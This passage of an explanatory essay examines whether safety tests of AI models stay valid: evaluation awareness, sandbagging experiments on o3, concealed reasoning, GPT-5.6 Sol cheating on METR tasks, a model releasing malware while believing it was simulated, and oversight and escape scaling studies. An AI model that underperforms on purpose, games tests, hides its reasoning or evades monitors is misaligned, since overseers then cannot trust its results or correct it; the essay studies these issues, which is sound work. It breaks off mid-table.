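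This is probably the best kind of evidence available, because the researchers changed the model's awareness of being tested and observed the effect. But altering a model's internal activity could also cause misbehaviour by making the model less competent. Participants in a forum thread, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, point out that Anthropic compared the result with random changes to the model, and they hope to see comparisons with changes that harm its performance equally. One of them complains that Anthropic did not rerun all its alignment tests with the awareness suppressed. Until somebody does this for a new model, nobody can say how much of its good behaviour would remain without that awareness.

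### Guessing what the test is for

A model that notices a test can still be wrong about what the testers want. In Needham and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified a test's purpose 84 per cent of the time when it could choose from a list, but only about half the time when the questions were open-ended. In both cases, it was not told that it was looking at a test.

Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published a study on 3 November 2026 in which wrong guesses seem to have mattered a lot. According to the news site Infobae, they ran six models through a safety test that measures whether a model respects warnings. They compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where the same models had been doing real work. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. If models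 simply behaved better for testers, they should have done better in the test.

The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. They succeeded 46.1 per cent of the time overall, but the rate depended on what they identified as the purpose of the test. When they correctly identified it as a test of whether they would respect warnings, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. The rate was only 22.8 per cent when they identified it as a test of resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The lower rate makes sense, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will treat it as something to ignore.

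Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample. They also did not assign the guesses at random, so the cases in which models guessed wrong may have been harder. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than its direction, which was the same for all six models.

Errors in this direction are less frightening, but they also damage a test. In the Bayesian example, suppose that confusion cuts the share of safe systems that pass from 95 to 60 per cent, while 20 per cent of unsafe ones still pass. A failure then raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 10 to about 18 per cent, instead of to 64. Testers would reject or retrain many safe systems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from the study. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in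 real use, so the test still helped somewhat in comparing models, even though its estimate of the rate was wrong.

Transformer reports that Anthropic found the more familiar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which generally behaved unusually well once it had recognised a test. This doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the purpose of some tests is easy to guess. For example, a model that suspects a test while it has a chance to cheat can tell what the testers hope to see.

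Models also mistake real work for a test, as they did in up to 23.5 per cent of Hsu and Arnesen's real cases. The rate across all real use is probably far lower, because they chose cases that resembled their test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about scoring or oversight in only about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations. But these rare mistakes can do more damage than a spoiled test. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on the real internet after persuading itself that it was still in a simulation.

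### Behaving differently on purpose

A system may behave differently in a test for many reasons, and only some of them are strategic. Some drivers slow down near a police car to avoid a fine and speed up again once it is out of sight, while others had drifted over the limit and the car reminded them. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.5 was more like the second kind of driver, and that recognising a test reminded it of its ethical principles. It found no sign of a desire to deceive. Volkswagen's software also behaved differently in tests, though it had no desires. Whichever explanation is right, the test results are misleading because the cues that changed the behaviour are missing in real use.

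Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that goes beyond the story of the task. A model can metagame without being right about the scoring or misbehaving. In one of their scenarios, o3 reasoned more about who might be checking its answers as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. A critic on LessWrong, in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, doubts that their published transcripts show metagaming at all. Much of o3's written reasoning is so garbled that it is hard to be sure.

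Experimenters can learn more by changing only the incentive in a task, since a strategy should change with the incentive but a fixed habit should not. In one such experiment, o3 answered questions after learning that a score above a certain threshold would stop its developers from deploying it. In a second version, a score *below* the threshold would stop them. Over the course of training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the version where a high score would stop deployment. The finished o3 misbehaved in 10.8 per cent of samples in this scenario, which tests for deliberate underperformance, up from 1.7 per cent at the end of the training that improved its abilities.

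Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. It matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, because developers use the results to decide how strong their safeguards must be. A model that could attack a power grid but answered the test questions badly would get weaker safeguards than it needed. In its Risk Report, Anthropic suggests that a misaligned model might underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce its monitoring. People could also instruct a model to underperform, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests.

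The o3 experiment is evidence that a model can do badly on purpose, but it differs greatly from Bostrom's scenario. The experimenters told the model what was at stake, so it did not have to work that out for itself. It deliberately did badly about one time in nine, and it often wrote about the incentive to do so where the experimenters could read it. A system that hid its aims through months of testing would need to be far more consistent and discreet.

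However, models may be learning to hide such reasoning. In another scenario, which gives o3 a motive to falsify records, o3 misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of samples before its safety training and in 0.7 per cent afterwards. The share of samples with metagaming also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The model may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or not to write its calculations down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. They warn that training a model against suspicious reasoning may only teach it to conceal that reasoning.

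### Restoring the factory settings

timtyler suggested restoring the machine to its factory settings between tests. Testers of language models already do something like this, since they normally start each run with a fresh copy that remembers nothing of the last one. Evaluation awareness has grown anyway, because the models acquire it in training and bring it to their first test. A mechanic could have reset a Volkswagen before every inspection without making any difference, since the software that recognised the test was part of the factory settings. Ofria's organisms had no need to remember earlier tests either. The population adapted because the ones that failed left no descendants.

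Developers would have to undo part of a model's training to remove its ability to tell when it is being tested, and they would then be testing a different system from the one they meant to release. Resetting the model between runs is still useful because it keeps the runs independent. It also lets testers start the model from the same state twice and change only one thing, such as whether it has reason to expect a test. Such experiments have produced some of the best evidence on this subject.

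### Redesigning the harness

timtyler's other answer, that testers who find a problem redesign the test, describes quite well what Ofria did. When he discovered that the organisms recognised his test inputs, he replaced them with random ones drawn from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates went on rising. The organisms now did the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, so some of them got through the test by luck and replicated faster afterwards. Ofria then gave up on the separate test. He tracked replication rates in the live population and removed any organism as soon as it was about to outpace its ancestors, and that worked.

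Redesign eventually succeeded, after one or two ruined experiments. But Ofria only knew his tests were failing because he could watch the rates rise outside them. He solved the problem by monitoring real behaviour instead of building a better test.

AI developers have tried his first remedy, making tests resemble real use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes real conversations, removes the personal details, and has a new model continue them before its release. This worked well for chat in one early exercise, which used 1.3 million conversations. According to the software blog ngloverr, the models could hardly tell that they were being tested.

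Agents are harder to fool because a test has to imitate the tools they use as well as the people they talk to. OpenAI has a second language model invent the tools' responses from records of the original session, and inconsistent responses can show the agent that the setting is artificial. OpenAI adds that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Anthropic has been building test scenarios from its own internal transcripts and adding realistic infrastructure, yet Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were still more suspicious of being tested than its other recent models. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, quotes the company as expecting the problem to grow as models become more capable. More realistic tests have therefore worked when testers could copy real use almost exactly, but they have struggled to keep up when testers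 had to invent part of the setting.

There is also a limit to how realistic better engineering can make a test. Testers worry most about what a system would do if it had a real chance to escape human control permanently, but they can't give it that chance. They can only simulate one, and a capable system has good reason to doubt that people would be careless enough to offer a real one. Records of past use don't help, because they don't include any such situation.

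Both companies therefore also monitor their models in real use, as Ofria did in the end. If people watch real work as closely as tests, a system gains much less by telling the two apart. But the system may come to behave well only where it expects somebody to be watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that handles sensitive data and misbehaves because it concludes that nobody is keeping records. Monitors also miss things, and one that flags a payment after it has gone through can't replace a test that would have prevented it. Ofria could delete an organism as soon as it misbehaved, whereas Bostrom's unfriendly AI would wait to misbehave until nobody could delete it.

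## Whether tests on weaker systems carry over to stronger ones

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by testing early, while a system is still too weak to escape or to keep up a long deception. They would correct its faults, make it a little stronger and test it again. This works only if they can learn enough about the stronger system from tests on the weaker one.

### Starting small

timtyler expected people to correct their mistakes with intelligent machines as they had with other machines, and he called talk of having only one chance "engineered confusion and scaremongering".

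In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's approach to AI safety, a commenter called jacob_cannell suggested that developers test safety while they had only "a population of 100 child like AGIs". They would look for altruism in these simple systems, keep the safest designs, and repeat the test as the population became larger, faster and more knowledgeable.

Another commenter, eli_sennesh, objected that the plan needs a safety property that still holds when the system gets more computing power, and some way to demonstrate it. Nate Soares of MIRI endorsed the objection. jacob_cannell answered that experiments could demonstrate the property at each new size, and that nobody can guarantee the safety of future human populations either. As an example of a suitable property, eli_sennesh imagined a system that would become less certain of its goals as its resources grew, and so would act more cautiously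 until people had trained it further.

The plan works best when the steps are small, because testers then have to predict only the next system. But it assumes that the system stays weak during the test. One of timtyler's critics pointed out that starting a test of a self-improving AI might amount to releasing it. The plan also gives testers no way to tell whether a step is small, because a new system can resemble the old one in everything they measure and still differ in some way they haven't measured.

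### What went wrong with Ariane 5

This problem has also occurred outside AI. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course about 37 seconds after ignition and broke up. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, traced the accident to software that had flown on the slower Ariane 4 without failing this way.

The software ran in the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One part of it aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this part still ran for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

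During those 40 seconds the software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that can't hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never got that high. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit and the conversion failed. The specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error.

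The rocket's backup unit had the same hardware and software, and it had failed for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as real measurements. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

A duplicate unit protects against random breakdowns but not against a design fault, because the same fault stops both units. According to Lions, the programme's engineers had concentrated on random hardware failures.

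To find the fault, the engineers needed to feed the unit simulated signals from Ariane 5's predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. They never did this, because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault. Neither would more of the tests the engineers had already run on the unit, though these were rigorous and some used harsher conditions than any Ariane 5 would encounter in flight.

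They missed a second opportunity when they simulated complete flights. They had planned to include the real unit, but in 1992 decided to use a software model instead, partly because they considered the real one fully tested. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with data from the actual flight and reproduced the failure.

A careful reader of the program could also have found the fault. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error, but they protected only four, to limit the load on the computer. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about the one that destroyed the rocket, and the inquiry found no evidence that anybody had compared that variable with trajectory data.

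The accident partly supports timtyler's view. An ordinary ground test would have caught the fault, and the failure was recoverable, since Ariane 5 flew again the next year and stayed in service until 2023. But the weaker rocket's good record had helped persuade competent people to skip that test. The inquiry recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

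AI developers would find that advice harder to follow. Ariane's engineers knew the new trajectory and could have fed it into the old software. Nobody has equivalent information about an AI that does not exist yet, so developers can't be sure which of their assumptions will fail for it.

### The claim that there is only one try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the change from what they call Before to After matters more than any other change of conditions. Before, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, "because it would succeed". Readers quote this passage in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*.

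The book's online supplement gives the example of somebody who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country. They first make him mock dictator of a town, where the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. His good conduct there reveals little about what he would do with an army. Bob need not be pretending, unlike the AI in Bostrom's sandbox argument. He may never have thought about seizing power because he has never had a realistic chance.

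Yudkowsky used the phrase "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, where he said that people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he compares such a try to NASA's Mars Observer. NASA lost contact with the probe after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The likely cause was fuel vapour that leaked into the pipes and accumulated there during months of weightlessness, which no ground test had reproduced. NASA lost the probe even though it had experience with earlier ones and knew the relevant physics.

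In *More Was Possible* (2025), the editor Clara Collier argues that the book's claim of "one shot" depends on an unstated premise, that present AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach anybody how to control one. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she expects people to get more than one shot. She thinks the argument needs a sudden leap in ability, which the book doesn't justify, though Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on one. In a comment quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says that gradual progress might save people, but doesn't claim that it definitely will.

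*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* extends the Bob analogy to many generations of Bobs, who begin as interns and become managers, then real mayors, then governors of provinces. For the book to be right, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. It also seems unlikely that an early model would care only about taking over the world, yet patiently leave the job to its successors. The piece predicts that people will see failures of increasing size and that, if disaster comes, they will have "had many shots and missed them all".

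The researcher also argues that abilities will arrive in stages. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete quadruples each year, an AI will match a top human hacker first, then a top hacking team, then a powerful state, with some time between each. These intervals may be shorter than the post assumed, because AISI estimated in May 2026 that task lengths were doubling every 4.2 months, or growing about sevenfold a year.

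The incidents of 2026 fit quite well with the prediction that failures would be visible. But commenters replied that developers patch each failure without solving the underlying problem. If testers fix every fault their monitoring detects, only the faults it can't detect remain. The first real test of that monitoring then comes with an AI capable of taking over, and if the monitoring fails, nobody can improve it and try again.

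Yudkowsky and his critics can both be right, because gradual progress gives people more warning but not a second attempt at the last step. The warning helps only if developers notice the danger and stop, and the critics are relying on them to do so.

Another commenter observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions does not by itself prove a method will fail. That is true, but such a change sometimes does cause failure, as it did with Ariane 5. Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that the moon landing worked the first time because engineers had learned enough from less dangerous work that closely resembled it. The difficulty is finding work on weaker AI that resembles the dangerous case closely enough.

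Yudkowsky denies that people will learn enough from weaker AIs, not that they can learn from them at all. In the comments under his 2026 essay, the alignment researcher Sam Marks calls this a quantitative disagreement, which the essay does nothing to settle. The historical examples can't settle it either, since some complicated machines have worked the first time and others have not.

### Karnofsky's comparison with cars

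Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were more like car safety research, and he explains in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* why cars are easier. A company crashes some test cars and learns roughly what will happen in a real crash. Drivers try the car where there is little traffic, and they will probably notice there if the steering is faulty. If a fault gets through, it usually leads to a few accidents, a recall and a new design, which the company tests again. Medicine is similar. Researchers try a drug in the laboratory, then on animals, then on people, and each stage predicts the next reasonably well.

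Karnofsky gives four reasons why AI may not work like this. One, the Lance Armstrong problem, is that an AI may only appear to behave well. The other three would remain even if the AI were completely sincere.

He names one of them after Shakespeare's King Lear, who asks his daughters how much they love him just before he divides his kingdom among them. Two flatter him, then treat him with contempt once they have the power. As long as people can switch an AI off or retrain it, they can observe only how it behaves under human control. To see how it would behave if it were in control, they would have to give it control. Car testing doesn't have this problem, because a car doesn't gain new options when it leaves the test track.

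This is the most serious of the four problems because testers can't solve it with a longer test. Karnofsky suggests that they could simulate opportunities to seize power and train the AI to refuse them. This could help, but only if the AI treats a simulated opportunity like a real one. It could also help to ask another AI, known to be honest, what the first one would do, but testers would need to have already solved the Armstrong problem.

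The second of the three is the lab mice problem. Researchers have to study weak systems because the strong ones don't exist yet. When Karnofsky wrote, hardly any AIs deceived their supervisors, so researchers had little to practise on. He expected this shortage to be temporary, and in 2026 it is much less of a problem. Some of OpenAI's agents have falsified their output, and its model o3 has deliberately done badly on tests. Researchers can now find out which remedies work on such models, as he hoped. He also worried that AI might improve so fast that researchers would have little time to use what they learned, and that is still a concern.

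Karnofsky calls his third worry the first contact problem, because preparing for an AI far beyond human ability may be like preparing to meet extraterrestrials. Such an AI might reason with concepts that people can't understand, or rearrange its own internals to mislead anyone who inspected them. Methods that worked on AIs of roughly human ability could fail without visible signs. Karnofsky doesn't think anyone should be very confident about this in either direction. It is the least testable of his worries, and it gives developers a reason to move slowly beyond the human level but no particular test to run.

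### A hundred requirements

John_Maxwell thought that a single error would mean failure. If so, the chance of success with a hundred requirements, each 99 per cent likely to be met, is only about 37 per cent. This assumes that the requirements are independent and that nobody can fix an error before it matters. If a single design decision instead determined whether all hundred were met, the chance of success would be 99 per cent.

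Repair also makes a large difference. Suppose that each round of testing has an 80 per cent chance of finding and repairing any given fault, and that repairs introduce no new ones. After k rounds, the chance that a particular requirement is still unmet is 0.01 × 0.2^k, so the chance that all hundred are met is

(1 − 0.01 × 0.2^k)^100

One round raises this from 37 to 82 per cent, and three rounds raise it to 99. This is why ordinary engineering often succeeds even though engineers make many mistakes.

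Now suppose that testers can't find and fix mistakes in ten of the requirements until the AI is powerful enough to win. If each of those ten has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the overall chance can't rise above about 90 per cent, however long the testing goes on. But 99 per cent may be too high for something nobody has tried. At 90 per cent each, the limit is about 35 per cent.

| Rounds of repair | All 100 testable early | Ten untestable, 99% each | Ten untestable, 90% each |
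|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 29% |
| 2 | 96% | 87% | 34% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% | 35% |

These invented numbers illustrate what the two sides would have to establish. Someone who expects gradual progress to work believes that the list of untestable requirements is short, or that experience with weaker AI makes each one very likely to be met, while Yudkowsky believes neither.

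A repair can also do damage that prevents further repairs. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio, and it worked on Mars for six years. In November 1982, as Yudkowsky recounts, engineers sent an update to help the ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. An AI that could resist changes to its goals would likewise leave its developers unable to repair it.

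Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers of early AGI put their effort into catching and correcting a misaligned model, without relying on getting its goals right the first time. The title refers to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The strategy is sensible as long as the model can't defeat the safeguards meant to catch and correct it.

Marks describes the risk as a series of tries, one at each level of ability, each with some chance of an irreversible catastrophe. If there are ten levels and the chance at each is 2 per cent, the total risk is about 18 per cent. If developers use what they learn from weaker AIs to halve the chance at every level, the total falls to about 10 per cent. On these made-up figures, early testing would be well worth doing, but it would not make the later levels safe.

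### An escaped machine in a stronger society

timtyler's comparison with escaped convicts gave him another reason to think that people could recover from a mistake. Convicts escape into societies of their peers, and he expected society to advance faster than any escaped machine. He added that governments break up or fence in any group that grows too powerful.

When asked whether there had ever been a superintelligent escaped criminal, timtyler could name only General Zod, a fictional villain from the Superman stories. Another commenter objected that revolutionaries have overthrown governments that were trying to stop them. timtyler replied that this has rarely happened in large, powerful democracies. That reply is reasonable for humans, who all learn at about the same speed, but an AI that could improve itself might learn faster.

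Suppose an escaped AI starts with a millionth of society's capacity, and society's capacity doubles every year. A million is about 2^20, so the AI needs about 20 more doublings than society to catch up. If it doubles its capacity every month, it gains 11 doublings a year and catches up in less than two years. If it doubles every six months, it gains only one a year and needs about 20 years. If it doubles once a year or less often, it never catches up.

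The starting point therefore matters less than the rate of growth. An AI that began with a thousandth of society's capacity and doubled every six months would need about ten years, which gives people a lot of time to find it. The calculation also assumes that nobody interferes, but companies would shut down the computers it was using and banks would freeze its accounts. Every incident survived so far involved a system that people could stop in this way.

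But an AI does not need to overtake all of society to do irreparable harm. It might be far ahead in one skill, such as breaking into computers, and behind in most others. It could also recruit people, as one of timtyler's critics suggested, and use some of society's resources against the rest. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a mostly favourable review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, finds substantial risk even in AIs that are not wildly superintelligent.

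Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first point at which AIs could disempower all humans if they tried. A single AI might reach that point alone, or several might reach it only by cooperating. The argument about escaped criminals applies much better to a single AI than to many that already run a country's companies and power stations, because those would not be fugitives. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that if every AI that society had come to depend on turned malicious at once, they could perhaps cause human extinction.

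Lawfare's review of the book calls the central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The same uncertainty weakens timtyler's argument, which depends on society improving faster than any system that escapes from it. His evidence comes from criminals, who could not make themselves more intelligent.

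## Whether human and machine testers can keep up with what they test

timtyler's symbiosis argument also depends on relative speed. If testers hand over more of their work to machines as the machines improve, then by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, its testers should have machines of nearly the same ability working for them. In this picture, the monkeys who have to build a cage for a man have other men to help them.

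AI testers already use machines. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures a new model. A program runs the model about a thousand times on a collection of software tasks and scores the runs. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, staff look for others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

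### Licklider's partnership

The idea of a symbiosis between people and computers is much older than timtyler's comment. The American psychologist Licklider (1960) took the word from biology in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. His example was the fig tree, which depends on a single species of insect for pollination, while the insect's larvae depend on the tree for food. He hoped that people and computers would come to depend on each other as closely.

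In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working time, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. A computer could do the converting. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and deal with very improbable situations. The computer might also make elementary evaluations, but its role there would be "clearly secondary".

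Under Licklider's division of labor, people would write a test's specification and judge whether the results were correct, while machines would run the trials. timtyler expected the machines' share to keep growing. Licklider had already seen systems in which people did only the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and he refused to call them symbiotic. He would probably also refuse to call a test harness symbiotic if a person merely approved whatever results the machines produced.

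Licklider also did not expect the partnership to last. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. From this he inferred that there would be about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He was willing to concede the distant future to machines alone. This is awkward for timtyler, because a partnership that ends before superintelligence arrives can't help anyone test it.

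*Cyborgism*, a LessWrong post about early GPT models, proposes something closer to Licklider's version. Its example is Loom, a tool in which a language model writes many continuations of a text, arranged as a tree, and a person prunes the branches and chooses which ones to continue. The person supplies all the goals. *Cyborgism* prefers this to autonomous research assistants because work on such assistants also helps people build dangerous agents. But it too treats the partnership as temporary. Its aim is to get as much useful work as possible out of the models before a powerful agent takes control, which it expects unless people coordinate to prevent it.

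### How far behind the testers can be

The symbiosis argument depends on the capability gap staying small. Testers can't rely on the system under test for help, because they don't yet know whether they can trust it. They have to use older machines, so the gap depends on how much older those machines are and how quickly machines improve.

METR's "time horizon" gives a rough idea of the size of this gap. It measures how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon of the best models has doubled every four months. If testers need L months to decide they can trust a model, and the horizon doubles every d months, the newest model's horizon will be 2^(L/d) times that of the best model they trust.

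If testers need eight months and the doubling time is four months, the newest system is ahead of what they have tested by a factor of four. That factor stays the same as long as both numbers hold, which is the situation timtyler had in mind. But if the doubling time falls to two months and the testers still need eight, the factor rises to 16. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, according to which AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, testers there would have to work twice as fast to keep the gap from growing.

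Whether a factor of four is small depends on the job. A weak tester is good enough for some work. For example, people can check a completed sudoku that they could never have solved. But finding a fault that somebody has hidden in a long program may be harder than writing the program.

### Ten generations of testers

Testers could also cross a large gap in small steps. People would test a machine slightly more capable than themselves, use it to test a slightly better one, and continue until they reached a superintelligence. Each step is easy compared with the whole distance, but every step has to work. If each has a 95 per cent chance of correctly certifying the next machine, the chance that all ten do is

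0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

At 99 per cent a step, it would be about 90 per cent.

This multiplication seems to assume that the steps are independent. If 95 per cent is each step's overall success rate, the chance that all ten succeed could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two steps ever fail in the same chain, to 95 per cent, if a shared cause makes all the steps fail together. But if 95 per cent is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, then 60 per cent is correct whether or not the steps are independent.

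The reliability may not stay at 95 per cent. It might rise, because a chain that has survived several steps is less likely to contain a fault that affects all of them, or it might fall, because each machine is harder to judge than the last. If it drops by one percentage point at every step, from 95 to 86 per cent, the chance that every step succeeds is 37 per cent.

If people find and repair half of the failed certifications before they do harm, the chance of success rises from 60 to 78 per cent. If they repair 80 per cent, it rises to 90 per cent. However, a bad certification is probably easier to correct near the start of the chain, where people can still check the machines' work. If they repair 80 per cent of the failures in the first five steps and none in the last five, the chance is 74 per cent. They would also have to re-examine every machine that a wrongly certified machine had helped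 to approve.

### Helping people judge work beyond them

Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as reliably supervising AI systems whose capabilities may exceed those of their evaluators. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people also struggle to supervise an agent that acts faster than they can review its work.

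The simplest remedy is assisted review. A person who can't check a 2,000-line program asks a model to criticise it. If the model flags line 840 as failing to check the password, the person only has to look at that line. But the person still doesn't know about any faults the model leaves out.

Debate is meant to address omissions by adding an opponent. Two models argue for different answers over several rounds, and a weaker judge reads the arguments and picks a winner. If one debater hides an inconvenient fact, the other has a reason to bring it up. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

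The early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, mostly favoured debate. Judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultant was human, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one.

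The questions in that experiment were about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. A debater could make up for much of the judge's disadvantage by quoting the right passage. A person judging a superintelligence might have the whole text and still not understand it, and the experiment provides little evidence about that case.

More recent work tests judges and critics that are actually weaker than the models they assess. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has a weak judge assess a stronger model's answers, and favours debate over both consultancy and showing the judge only the answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model critiques a stronger model's work instead of marking it right or wrong. The strong model learns from the critique and is then trained to do as well without one. Its scores improved on reasoning and alignment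 tests, which suggests that a tester can be somewhat weaker than the model it tests and still be useful.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that people ignore a model's eloquence and accept a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is one in four and the checks are independent, a false claim passes five checks about once in a thousand times. Someone must still break the claim into parts that people can check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* warns that open-ended agent work often has no such parts. It describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank these methods for agents in real use.

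### Success rates at a given gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap widens. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Houdini's score at a game is D points above the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

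1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

so a Guard who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. They measured general ability separately, with ratings based on which chatbot's answers people prefer, and worked out how much each extra point of general ability improved a model's play.

They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
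|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The other figures are low even though they assume the Guard's side can use as many intermediate models as would help to bridge the gap.

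One result largely supports timtyler's expectation that testers would benefit from smarter machines. In three of the four games, extra ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis, and in Debate and Wargames the cleverer Houdinis hardly did better. Backdoor Code was the exception, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, though they were no better at hiding them. The benefit to testers wasn't enough to overcome a gap of 400 points.

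Engels and colleagues also studied *nested oversight*, a mathematical model of the chain of generations. More steps make each gap smaller but give the chain more chances to fail. Whether adding steps helps depends on how well a Guard does against a Houdini of equal general ability. The table applies their formula to a general gap of 500 points, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both Guard and Houdini.

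| Guard's advantage at equal ability | Success in one step | Success with the best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% (one step) |
| 200 points | 15% | 18% (two steps) |
| 400 points | 36% | 50% (three steps) |
| 800 points | 85% | 93% (three steps) |

Nesting therefore helps only overseers who already have an advantage. Real testers have advantages over a system of equal ability, since they choose the tasks, can reset the system, and can often read its reasoning. A chain of testers becomes much more plausible if good harness design is worth several hundred points, but nobody has measured how many it is worth.

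If developers have to repeat the whole exercise for each new system, even a small risk adds up. Engels and colleagues suggest expressing this risk as a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half. With a 5 per cent chance of permanent failure each time and a new system every four months, the half-life is about 13.5 rounds, or four and a half years.

The percentages are not very useful as forecasts. The Houdinis deceived because they were instructed to, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and role-playing an escape is quite different from escaping. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. Engels and colleagues add that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors grow or shrink along the chain.

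### METR's measurement ceiling

Testers can't tell whether they are keeping up unless they can measure how capable the newest systems are. METR's method can't find a model's limits unless the model fails some of the tasks. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a skilled person eight hours or more. The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

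Cheating made testing even harder in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated runs with cheating.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
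|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
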